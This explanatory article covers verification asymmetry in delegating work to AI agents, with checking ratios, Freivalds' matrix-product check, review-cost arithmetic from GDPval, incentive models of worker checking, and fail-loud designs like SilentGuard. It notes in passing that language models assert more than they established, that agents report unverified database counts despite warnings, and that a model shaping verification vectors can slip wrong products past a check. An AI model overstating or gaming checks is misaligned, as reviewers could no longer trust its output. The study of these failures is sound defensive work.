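# Verification asymmetry in agent deployment: tasks that are cheap to check and tasks that are not

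## What makes a task cheaper to check than to do?

Verification asymmetry is the difference between the effort needed to produce a piece of work and the effort needed to check it. A hard sudoku may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. An essay full of factual statements may take an afternoon to write and several days to check, because someone has to trace each statement to a source. The difference matters more now that people hand work to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that take a goal from a person and pursue it over many steps, such as searching the web, running code or sending messages. (The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* acknowledges that the term's definition is still changing.) An agent can often produce in minutes what would take a person days. If the checking still takes days, the person who receives the work has to take the time to check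 it or accept it on trust.

A checker is whatever determines whether a piece of work is accepted. It can be a suite of software tests, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, a simple rule (an invoice total must equal the sum of its lines), another AI model or a person. A silent error is a mistake that gets past every checker and reaches the user, or the agent's next step, without any signal. For example, *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wen and colleagues ran 87,840 small AI models on five makes of processor. In roughly 1,700 cases, a program tried to read an entry outside its table of data. Nvidia's and Intel's processors raised an error, but AMD's returned a plausible number and kept running.

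Fail-loud design means building an agent's workflow so that a mistake stops the work or raises a visible signal, as the bad lookup did on the Nvidia and Intel chips. This requires a checker that takes little enough effort that someone will run it on every output, and for some work no such checker exists.

The checking ratio, R/H, compares the time a competent person would need to check an output (R) with the time that person would need to produce it (H). A market analysis that takes ten hours to write and seven to check has a ratio of 0.7. A ratio near 0 means that checking takes almost no time compared with doing the task, and a ratio of 1 means that it takes just as long. R is defined only once someone has decided what the check must establish and how sure the checker needs to be. For example, anyone can skim a contract in a minute, but checking it for harmful clauses takes longer.

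### Three groups of tasks

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, sorts tasks into three groups. Some are much easier to check than to do, such as sudoku and crosswords. Some take about as long either way, and Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers. Others take longer to check than to propose: the essay full of facts, or a novel diet. Anyone can recommend eating only bison and broccoli, and it would take years to find out if the advice is good for the general population. (Wei goes on to predict which tasks AI will learn first, which is a separate matter.)

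A task is easier to check than to do when the checker can skip some of the producer's work. A sudoku solver tries out candidates and abandons most of them, while the checker only looks over the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes of the finished grid. Adding two long numbers involves no search. One pass over the digits produces the sum, and a full check also has to read every digit, so the checker has nothing to skip.

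The diet comparison is a little unfair, because stating a diet takes seconds, but stating one that is known to work would take the same years of trials that the checker faces. Likewise, a careful author who looks up every fact while writing does the checking along the way. Where a task has a single right answer, the checker can always redo the work and compare, so the ratio of checking effort to production effort cannot rise far above 1. Ratios well above 1 mostly mean that the producer has asserted more than it established, which language models do fluently.

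The same piece of work can also be easy or hard to check, relative to doing it, depending on what is being checked. Wei counts a website like Instagram as easy to check because engineers need years to build it and a layperson can quickly see if it works. But while a layperson can quickly see whether the photos load, they can't quickly tell whether a stranger can read their messages. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) use security as their example of work that is fairly simple to write but very hard to verify, since verifying it can require a full audit.

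Zeng and colleagues also measured something close to R/H for AI agents. They counted how many times each of three open models from 2025 called its search tool when finding an answer and when checking a proposed one. BrowseComp, one of their benchmarks, consists of questions whose short answers must satisfy several obscure conditions, such as being a video game from 1992 whose series began with a record-breaking title. GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, needed far fewer searches.

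| Benchmark | Model | Calls to solve | Calls to verify | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 0.24 |
| BrowseComp | Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 0.35 |
| BrowseComp | K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 0.40 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.5 | 17.4 | 10.6 | 0.61 |
| GAIA | Qwen3-2507 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 0.81 |
| GAIA | K2 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.94 |

These counts measure machine effort, not how often the verdicts were right. They show that a label like "web research" is a poor predictor of the ratio between checking effort and doing effort. Checking an answer takes much less effort than finding it when the search is long, but nearly as much when a handful of searches is enough.

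### An exact case: checking a matrix product

Most checking ratios are estimates, but the ratio for matrix multiplication can be calculated exactly. Suppose an agent returns an n × n table of numbers, C, and claims that it is the product of two given tables, A and B. Each of the product's n² entries combines a row of A with a column of B, which takes about 2n operations by the schoolbook method. The whole product therefore takes about 2n³ operations, or 2×10¹² for n = 10,000. Redoing the multiplication would be a valid check, but it would take as many operations as the original task, giving a ratio of 1.

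The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper check in 1977. It runs as follows:

1. Flip a coin n times to make a random vector r, a column of n entries that are each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br), and at no point does anyone compute AB.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Compare the two columns. If they differ anywhere, C is wrong.

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the agent's C has 23 in place of 22. Checking with r = (0, 1) detects the error, because A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (23, 50). Checking with r = (1, 0) misses it, because both are (19, 43). Two of the four possible vectors of 0s and 1s detect the error.

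In general, each trial misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2 and never rejects a right one. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. With every other coin flip fixed, changing the j-th entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr by exactly that nonzero amount, so at most one of the two outcomes can leave it at zero. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) gives the same bound and states that a trial takes three matrix-vector products, or about 6n² operations. At n = 10,000, twenty trials take about 1.2×10¹⁰ operations, which gives a checking ratio of 0.006 in operations, and they miss a wrong product with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576.

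The guarantee holds only if the agent commits to C before anyone draws r, because an agent that knew r could alter C to agree on that one vector. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyzes this problem for a product supplied by a language model. If a fraction λ of the vectors is freshly random and the conversation with the model shapes the rest, the chance of missing an error in each round rises from 1/2 to 1 − λ/2. With half the vectors fresh, twenty rounds let a wrong product through about 3 times in 1,000, compared with about one in a million for fully random vectors. Checks that use the same sums every time always have this weakness, because infinitely many patterns of error leave those sums unchanged.

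The result is also weaker on real hardware. Veit timed a ten-trial version of the check on an Nvidia H100 processor. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the check took 185% as long as the multiplication. That fell to 2.5% at 8,192 rows and 0.48% at 32,768 rows. Processors also round numbers, so the check has to allow small differences. In Veit's tests, it never detected a single entry corrupted by half the tolerance threshold or less, but always detected one corrupted by one and a half times the threshold.

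In work on AI verification, Zeng and colleagues say that checking the product of two large matrices takes essentially as much work as multiplying them, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts the task with sudoku for the same reason. This is wrong for large matrices, which Freivalds' method can check in fewer operations. It is roughly right for small ones, since twenty trials of the method take fewer operations than schoolbook multiplication only above n = 60. It is also right for multiplying a matrix by a single vector. *Maverick* (2026), on outsourcing the computations inside language models, points out that Freivalds' method saves nothing there, because the check takes about as many operations as the task. Two similar tasks can therefore have check-to-do ratios of 0.006 and 1. Experts can misjudge which is which, and a high estimated ratio sometimes only means that the people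 estimating it don't know the faster check.

Faster multiplication methods narrow the gap between multiplying and checking but do not close it. In theory, the schoolbook method is far from the best known. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^(9/4) operations. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, explains the result for other researchers and adds an explicit algorithm. In November OpenAI released a second proof, that no algorithm can beat the exponent 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument and reports OpenAI's statement that it has formalised the result in the proof assistant Lean. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, which would have made multiplying almost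 as fast as checking. With an exponent of 9/4, the advantage of checking over the best possible multiplication still grows with n, but only as n^(1/4). At n = 10,000 that is a factor of 10 before constants, compared with thousands for the schoolbook method. Maier adds that the result does not change practical computing.

Such a proof of asymmetry is unusual. Most computer scientists believe that solving sudoku-like puzzles of growing size is fundamentally harder than checking their solutions, but nobody has proved it. This question is known as P versus NP.

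### One case and all cases

Confirming that a program has a bug is much easier than confirming that it has none. Someone who claims there is a bug can supply an input that makes the program fail, and the listener can confirm the claim by running the program once on that input. The claim that there are no bugs covers every input the program could ever receive, so no single run can confirm it.

Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concludes that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This is slightly too strong, because a function with few enough inputs can be tested on all of them, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. Dijkstra's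 solution was to reason from the circuit's internal structure, so that one argument covers all the cases.

Freivalds' check also tests a statement about all cases, because "C equals AB" covers a hundred million entries at n = 10,000. The random vector mixes every entry of a row into one sum, so each trial has an even chance of revealing a single wrong entry anywhere in the matrix, and 20 trials find it with near certainty. Ordinary prose has no such way to combine its statements into one test. If a report makes 500 factual statements and one is false, a reader who checks 20 at random has a 4% chance of finding it.

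Much the same is true outside software. Finding a solution proves that one exists, but John D. Cook asks in his post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* how someone who hasn't found one can know they looked hard enough. For some mathematical problems, the solver can supply a certificate, which is extra material that proves there is no solution and is quick to check. Such certificates are seldom available in strategy or research.

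Confirming a reported security hole is usually quick, even when finding it takes great skill. Optimists about delegation find this hopeful, because one AI can search another's code for holes and demonstrate each one it finds. Confirming that no holes remain is harder. After the reported holes are fixed, a search that finds nothing more is weak evidence unless the searcher has a high detection rate (the share of errors it catches), and measuring that rate is a separate task.

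### What raises the cost of checking

The most basic obstacle to checking a task is the lack of an agreed standard. Two competent reviewers will agree on whether a sudoku is solved correctly, but they may disagree on whether a marketing plan is good. Even very technical work can lack a standard. Veit describes four programs that could all accurately be labeled "supports FP8", an eight-bit number format, but whose results agree only to about one part in a hundred. Three of them would fail a test that required closer agreement, but only because nobody wrote down what the label means.

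A task is also harder to check when its output contains many independent claims, because each has to be checked separately. When claims depend on one another, an error in one tends to affect the others, which gives a checker more chances to notice it. Dijkstra observed that if each of a program's N parts is right with probability p, the whole program is right with probability p^N. By the same arithmetic, if each of 100 independent claims has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 37%.

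Omissions are hard to check for. A reader can follow up every source that a literature review cites, find each one accurately reported, and still not learn that the review left out the most important study. Because nothing in the review points to the missing study, the reader has to repeat the search to find it, which brings the effort of checking closer to the effort of doing the task.

Some outcomes arrive too late to help with checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. No amount of spending on the day of synthesis would have revealed them. The paper contrasts such cases with mathematical proofs, which a reader can accept as correct without understanding how an AI system came up with them. When outcomes are delayed, R measures waiting time rather than working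 hours, and during that time people either hold the work back or use it unchecked.

Checking can also be hard because few people have the expertise, even if it takes them little time. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on scientists who delegate research to agents, observes that judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. A scientist who delegated the choice because they lacked that knowledge therefore cannot check it either. Something similar holds for AI checkers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, language models judged one another's answers on nine sets of problems. Logic puzzles and mathematics were easier to verify, relative to how hard they were to solve, than questions that depend on specialist or general knowledge, where a model that lacks the relevant fact is poorly placed to recognise it in another model's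 answer.

### The right product, built right

Everything so far concerns whether an output meets its specification, the explicit statement of what a correct output must satisfy. Checking whether the specification describes what the person wanted is a separate task that takes its own effort. Software engineers have long distinguished the two. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Barry Boehm with the standard wording from 1984, in which the question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?" *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), which reproduces definitions written for NASA, warns that verification alone will not ensure that a system is useful. The distinction has carried over to AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)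 covers verification and validation in separate sections.

Even a simple request can be ambiguous. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reading keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that appears more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Code for either reading runs without error, and a test suite written by someone with the wrong reading in mind would pass the wrong program. Easy checking doesn't help when the checker and the agent have misread the request in the same way.

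Writing the specification in formal language removes the ambiguity, but the specification can still omit a requirement in a way that is hard to notice. Lahiri describes a formal specification that a language model wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that none appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but an automated test of the specification showed that it did not require the result to contain any of the shared elements. A program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it, and a proof checker would have passed that program as correct.

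## When does using an agent pay once checking is counted?

Handing a task to an agent saves time only if reviewing the result, and redoing it when it is bad, takes less time than doing the task yourself. That depends on the checking ratio and on how often the agent's work is good enough to keep. OpenAI researchers measured both for office work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. They built the tasks from the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In one task, reproduced in a 2026 poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into an illustrated PDF procedure for taking reservations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation ranked finished files from human experts and AI models, two or more at a time,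 without knowing who or what had made them.

### Try once, then do it yourself

Suppose an expert lets a model attempt a task, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Let M be the time the model takes and w the chance that its result is good enough. As before, H is the time the expert takes to do the task, and R is the time the expert takes to check a result.

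The expert spends M + R whatever happens. With probability 1 − w the review ends in a rejection, and the expert then spends a further H. The expected time is therefore

M + R + (1 − w)H

and the speed-up is H divided by that sum. A speed-up below 1 means that the expert would have finished sooner without the model.

On the 220 tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues put H at 404 minutes on average and R at 109 minutes, which gives a checking ratio of 0.27. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and matched or beat the human expert's file 39% of the time. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast as without the model. The other rows below show the same calculation for three older OpenAI models. The last column is for an expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one passes.

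| Model | w | Speed-up with no review | Try once | Keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

These models are all obsolete, and their win rates are now only of historical interest, but the results still show that review removes most of the apparent speed-up. GPT-5 seems 90 times as fast as an expert if nobody checks its output. With review, the task takes 360 minutes, and the model accounts for less than five of them. Experts were slower with GPT-4o, the fastest of the four models, than without it.

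The results are similar for money. At median wages, the average task costs $361 to do and $86 to review. GPT-5's output is 474 times cheaper than an expert's before review and 1.18 times cheaper after it.

The "keep trying" column assumes that each attempt takes M + R and succeeds with probability w, so the expert gets an acceptable file after (M + R)/w on average. Patwardhan and colleagues think this overstates the time, since the expert would improve the instructions after each failure and review faster with practice. But it could also understate the time, because it gives every attempt the same 39% chance of success, and a task the model has already failed is probably harder than average. In the extreme case, GPT-5 would always succeed on 39% of the tasks and always fail on the others. A second attempt at each failed task would then raise the expected time from 360 minutes to 429, which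 is longer than the expert would take without the model.

### Break-even and ceiling

Two results follow from the formula. Using the model pays when M + R + (1 − w)H is less than H, which simplifies to

w > (M + R)/H

The expert always spends M + R and saves H with probability w. When M is only a few minutes, the break-even value of w is roughly the checking ratio. For these tasks, the break-even is 27% with GPT-4o's running time and 28% with GPT-5's, so o4-mini, with a w of 29.1%, was barely worth using. Measured in money instead of time, the break-even is 24%. The same break-even applies to each further attempt, as long as the chance of success doesn't fall.

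Review time also limits the possible gains. Even if the model were perfect and instantaneous (w = 1 and M = 0), the expert would still spend R reviewing each output, so the work would be 3.7x faster (H/R) and 4.2x cheaper. A better model can't raise these figures as long as someone reviews every output and each review takes the same time.

Win rates have risen a great deal since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports 70.9% for wins and ties together, with outputs produced at more than 11 times the speed of experts and for less than 1% of the cost. The speed and cost figures don't include review. At that speed, the model took up to 37 minutes per task. With the older values of R and H, the formula gives a speed advantage of between 1.5x and 1.8x instead of more than 11x, and a cost advantage of about 1.9x instead of more than 100x. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for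 GPT-5.5, which gives a speed advantage of about 2.4x before adding the model's own time. These are rough estimates, because they combine new win rates with review times from 2025. As models improve, review takes up a larger share of the expected time, rising from 30% with GPT-5 to nearly two thirds at GPT-5.5's win rate.

Other tasks have checking ratios close to 0 or 1. The table below applies the same formula to tasks with ratios of 0.01 and 0.9, leaving out the model's time.

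| w | R/H = 0.01 | R/H = 0.27 | R/H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.6x | 1.1x | 0.66x |
| 84.9% | 6.2x | 2.4x | 0.95x |
| 99% | 50x | 3.6x | 1.10x |
| 100% | 100x | 3.7x | 1.11x |

When checking takes 90% as long as doing the task, the agent has to be right more than 90% of the time to be any help, and even a perfect agent saves only a tenth of the expert's time. An agent with GPT-5.5's win rate would slow the expert down. When checking takes 1% as long, an agent that fails 98 times out of 100 is still worth trying. Redoing failed work takes up most of the time until w gets close to 99%, so almost every improvement in the agent saves time. The model's own running time also matters here. One percent of 404 minutes is about four minutes, roughly what GPT-5 took to produce its output, and including that running time would lower the maximum speedup from 100x to about 47x.

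The same improvement in a model can save a lot of time in one job and almost none in another. Raising the success rate from 84.9% to 99% multiplies the speed-up by eight when checking is quick, but only turns a small loss of time into a small gain when checking takes 90% as long as doing the task.

### How far the figures hold

The 109 minutes were spent ranking files, not checking one file before sending it to a client. Patwardhan and colleagues took the time each grader spent the first time they judged a given task. Graders read at least two files and also had to learn the request and its reference material, which an expert who goes on to do the task by hand would need to learn anyway. Including the extra reading and the learning time makes R too high. But a grader can prefer one report to another without tracing a single figure to its source, so 109 minutes is probably too short for work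 in which one wrong figure matters.

H is also less certain than it looks, because it rests on the experts' own estimates, which other professionals then checked and corrected. A table elsewhere in the same paper gives the average completion time of the 220 tasks as 9.49 hours, rather than 404 minutes (6.7 hours). The longer time would put the checking ratio at 0.19 and the ceiling at 5.2x.

Another problem is that the published speed-ups apply an average win rate to an average task length. Models did best on tasks under two hours and worse as tasks got longer, so the tasks that experts would have to redo are longer than average. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and the model succeeds on 50% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it succeeds on 28%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the expected time rises from 360 minutes to 393, which removes three quarters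 of GPT-5's saving.

Some of the simplifications understate how much time the model saves. An expert who finds a mistake will often fix it and keep the rest. If fixing takes half as long as starting again, GPT-5's speed-up rises from 1.12x to 1.7x, and the break-even condition largely disappears, because even a bad draft saves half a day. The comparison also leaves out the review that a human expert's work would normally get. If that work also gets 109 minutes of review, the ceiling, which assumes a perfect model and so doesn't depend on how long fixing takes, rises to 4.7x.

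The standard for "good enough" matters at least as much. Here w is the chance that the model's file is at least as good as an expert's, but plenty of useful work falls short of that. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 files that had lost to a human's. The experts most often judged the file acceptable but weaker than the human one, and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If an employer would accept everything else, w rises to about 82% and the speed-up to about 2.2x. Changing the standard alone can therefore nearly double the model's benefit.

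A more serious weakness is that the formula treats review as perfect: the reviewer rejects every bad output and accepts every good one. Experts who ranked the same files agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so on many tasks there is no single verdict for a perfect reviewer to reach. Let d be the reviewer's detection rate. The expert then redoes only the outputs that they reject, and the expected time becomes

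M + R + (1 − w)dH

With GPT-5 and a detection rate of 70%, the time per task is 286 minutes, a speed-up of 1.4x. The expert seems to have saved over an hour per task by missing errors. But 18% of all tasks end with an unnoticed substandard file, and about a third of accepted outputs are wrong (the silent-error share). If an employer measures only time and cost, careless reviewers will look the most productive.

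Patwardhan and colleagues also say that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Experts put roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures in this category, which works out to about one in every 55 tasks. If reviewers catch nine out of ten of these mistakes, one gets through about every 550 tasks. At $54 saved per task, the total saving over 550 tasks is about $30,000. A single wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than that, though it's hard to imagine such an expensive mistake in a concierge's reservation procedure.

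### A worker who decides how much to check

In the case so far, the expert reviews every output in full. But in most jobs nobody can see how carefully a worker has checked something, and the person who spends two hours checking is seldom the one most harmed by a missed error. At GPT-5.5's win rate, skipping the check saves nearly three hours on an average task. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models what a rational worker does in this position.

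The worker chooses x, the probability of giving the task to the AI, and s, the effort to put into checking. Both range from 0 to 1. (Huang and colleagues write d for x, but here d is the detection rate.) If the check finds an error, the worker does the task by hand.

Checking has diminishing returns. In the paper's main example the detection rate is

d = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

where α is the worker's skill at checking. A worker with α = 0.5 catches a third of the AI's errors with half the maximum effort, but doubling the effort only raises that to a half.

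By default, the worker succeeds at the task 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The institution that employs the worker gains 14 or loses 12, and it bears 30% of the worker's effort costs. Checking costs the worker s, the AI's time costs nothing, and doing the task by hand costs 5(1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency. With β = 0.5, that is 2.5.

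If p is the chance of success and c is the worker's effort, the worker's payoff is 14p − 6 − c and the institution's is 26p − 12 − 0.3c. When the worker does the task by hand, the worker gets 2.0 and the institution gets 6.75. When the worker delegates and checks nothing, p falls to 0.65 and c to zero. The worker then gets 3.1, which is 1.1 more than by hand, and the institution gets 4.9, which is 1.85 less.

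Checking changes the worker's payoff to 3.1 + 2.8d − s. The 2.8 is the value to the worker of being certain to catch any error, after allowing for the chance that the AI made none, the work of redoing the task and the chance of failing again. The first small amount of effort raises d at a rate of 2α, so each unit of that effort adds 5.6α to the payoff and subtracts 1. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the worker only if α is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18. Below that, the worker does best by delegating everything and checking nothing. The institution's payoff is 4.9 + 6.56d − 0.3s, so by the same reasoning it would want anyone with α above 0.02 to check.

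Solving for the best effort at several levels of skill gives the following results for β = 0.5.

| Worker | Effort s | Errors caught | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| α = 0.10 | 0 | 0% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 0.37 | 15% | 3.17 | 5.81 |
| α = 0.50 | 0.67 | 40% | 3.55 | 7.34 |
| α = 1.00 | 0.68 | 58% | 4.03 | 8.48 |

Every worker in the table is better off with the AI than without it, but the institution benefits only if the worker's skill, α, is above about 0.37. Workers with skill between 0.18 and 0.37 do check the AI's work, but they catch too few errors to make up for its lower success rate, so the institution is worse off than it was without the AI. This harm comes entirely from workers having less at stake in the outcome than the institution does, since nobody in the model is lazy, biased or mistaken about the AI.

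### Why behaviour changes suddenly

In this model, a worker does best by delegating either every task or none, because for any fixed level of checking the payoff is linear in x, the share of tasks delegated. If delegating one task in ten is better than delegating none, delegating all ten is better still. A tiny change in ability can therefore move a worker from delegating everything to delegating nothing, or the reverse.

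Workers with α = 0.1 never find checking worthwhile. Delegating lowers their chance of success by ten percentage points, which reduces their payoff by 1.4. Doing the task by hand reduces it by 5(1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency, so the two options are equal when β is 0.72. A worker just above that efficiency does everything by hand, and one just below it delegates everything unchecked. Before the AI is available, the two workers are practically the same to the institution. Afterwards, it gets 7.08 from the first and 4.90 from the second.

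Differences in checking skill can produce a similar jump. A worker with β = 0.82 does the task by hand when α is below about 0.39. Above that, the worker delegates every task and raises checking effort from zero to 0.8 of the maximum.

Huang and colleagues describe sharp transitions between doing the task, delegating it with a check and delegating it without one. With their default numbers, though, the change from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual. At β = 0.5, checking effort is zero up to α = 0.18 and then climbs smoothly. The paper uses a different detection function to show that the change becomes abrupt if the first bit of checking finds almost nothing. This is often true of real work. For example, someone reviewing a financial model has to read the request and open the source files before they can spot any mistake, so people either do a proper review or skip it.

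The jump between doing and delegating also becomes less abrupt when Huang and colleagues add a small cost that grows with the square of x. Some workers then delegate part of their work, so the change is steep but continuous. There are still regions where the institution loses.

### Better AI and better incentives

In this model, a more reliable AI can make the institution worse off. When the AI's success rate is 65%, a worker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.1 does the task by hand, and the institution gets 7.2. At 70%, the same worker delegates the task and checks nothing, and the institution gets 6.2. If the worker believes the rate is 70% but it is still 65%, the institution gets only 4.9.

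This result depends on the AI being less reliable than the worker. For the β = 0.5 worker, unchecked delegation stops hurting the institution once the AI succeeds about 72% of the time. Given how often recent models match or beat experts in OpenAI's benchmark, many well-specified office tasks are probably past that point. But as the AI improves, the gap widens between what the worker checks and what the institution wants them to check. At an AI success rate of 85%, the worker checks only if α is above 0.42, up from 0.18 before, because there are fewer errors to find. The institution would still want a check from any worker with α above 0.05.

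The remedies in the paper have mixed effects. If the institution can observe checking, it can pay for it, but a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort only modestly lowers the skill at which the β = 0.5 worker starts to check, from 0.18 to 0.14. Paying workers more for success helps in some cases, but in others it costs the institution more than it brings in. A shortage of time makes matters worse because workers who would have done the task by hand no longer can, and those who are poor at checking delegate without a check. Huang and colleagues find that training workers to check is usually a cheaper way to reach a given standard than training them to work faster, if a unit of each skill costs the same.

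Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible, and the model covers one worker doing one task, with no learning over time. Experiments are needed to show how people behave when checking takes a lot of effort. Huang and colleagues did fit the model to data on one clinician, who read 38 chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. A reading counted as a success if it agreed with expert radiologists on all 14 conditions. The success rate was 44.7% for the clinician alone, 36.8% for the AI alone and 39.5% for the two together. From these figures, they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and that checking took 62% as long as reading the X-ray unaided.

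According to the model, this clinician should ignore the AI. That seems right. The clinician was less accurate with the AI's help, and the recorded times were longer. The 62% is unreliable, though. Huang and colleagues got a lower figure than the recorded times by subtracting their estimate of the time spent on the computer interface. They also dropped the few cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI, which their model doesn't allow for.

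## Which errors can a fail-loud design expose?

In a fail-loud design, someone states a condition that every correct output must meet, and a program or a person tests each output against it. If an output fails, the workflow stops or flags the output as suspect, and the case goes to someone who can act on it, such as an expert who does the task by hand. An error that breaks no stated condition passes the test, so the choice of conditions determines which errors the design can expose.

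The idea comes from software engineering, where it is called "fail fast". The blog post *Background on “fail fast”* (2024) traces the term to Jim Gray of Tandem, a company that made fault-tolerant computers, and quotes his rule that a software module should either work correctly or detect the fault, signal failure and stop. Stopping was acceptable at Tandem because a second process was ready to take over. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Gray observed that faults in finished software are often transient, so the second process would often succeed where the first had failed. James Shore warns in *Fail Fast* that programs that work around their own errors fail in mysterious ways later.

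### The four steps in a working system

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) applies the four steps to agents that answer questions by querying databases. A database sometimes ignores part of a request and returns a plausible number with no error message. The paper tested 15 public research databases with plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter, and 11 silently mishandled at least one. Some counts were up to 691 times too large.

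Suppose an agent asks how many samples in a database are from lungs and also from women. The right answer is 50, but the database ignores the second filter and returns 120, the number of all lung samples. Because 120 looks plausible, SilentGuard, a system built by Dip and colleagues, sends two more queries, one with the second filter reversed and one without it. The count with the filter plus the count with it reversed must equal the count without it. A working database returns 50 and 70, which add up to 120. The faulty one returns 120 to all three queries, so the first two counts add up to 240 instead of 120. SilentGuard repeats the test once, then withholds the number and tells the agent which value it could not verify.

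Dip and colleagues planted faults like this one in a test database and varied what happened after a failed check. The table shows how often seven open models then gave a wrong count.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check at all | 74.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% |
| Warn the agent and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withhold the number | 1.7% |

A warning alone did almost nothing to stop the agents from reporting the number, though it lowered their average stated confidence from 1.00 to 0.43. Results varied among newer closed models. A warning cut GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but two other GPT-5.6 models were still wrong more than half the time. Withholding the number brought the wrong-answer rate below 2% for all three. For agents, withholding a result is therefore a very different design from flagging it, and a flag is useful only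 if whoever receives it will act on it.

SilentGuard seldom finds the right number. With a fault present, correct answers from the open models fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agents mostly answered that they could not determine the count. It also misses any fault that leaves its equation true. Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault after finishing the design, and on those, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. In one, the search matched word stems instead of whole words, which made all three counts wrong in a consistent way, so the check did not detect the fault.

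### What each check exposes

A workflow can include many kinds of check. The table lists six, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | Typical cost | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or format error | Almost nothing | Code that doesn't run, missing fields | Anything in the right form |
| Broken constraint | A little computing | Totals that don't add up, impossible dates | Wrong values that fit the constraint |
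| Failed test | Seconds or minutes, once someone has written the test | Wrong behaviour in the tested cases | Untested cases |
| Independent recomputation | Up to the cost of the task | Slips in arithmetic, copying or lookup | Mistakes that both versions share |
| Expert review | Minutes to days of skilled time | Unsuitable methods, weak arguments | Whatever the expert doesn't know or look for |
| Real-world outcome | Weeks to years of waiting, plus any harm done | Plans and predictions that fail | How the alternatives would have turned out |

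It makes sense to run the easy checks first, so that no expert spends time on a file that doesn't open. But passing several easy checks can't replace a laborious one, because a check exposes an error only if the error changes that check's result.

An agent forecasting sales for a new shop in a small town might assume that customers there will behave like those of the chain's city shops. The spreadsheet opens, the totals add up, the formulas pass their tests, and a second program that starts from the same assumption produces the same forecast. If the assumption is wrong, none of these checks will show it, because nobody has specified a condition for which shops are a fair comparison. Specifying one would require the same judgement that was delegated to the agent. A reviewer who knows small-town retail might object to the assumption. Otherwise, the error will become apparent in the sales figures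 a year after the shop opens.

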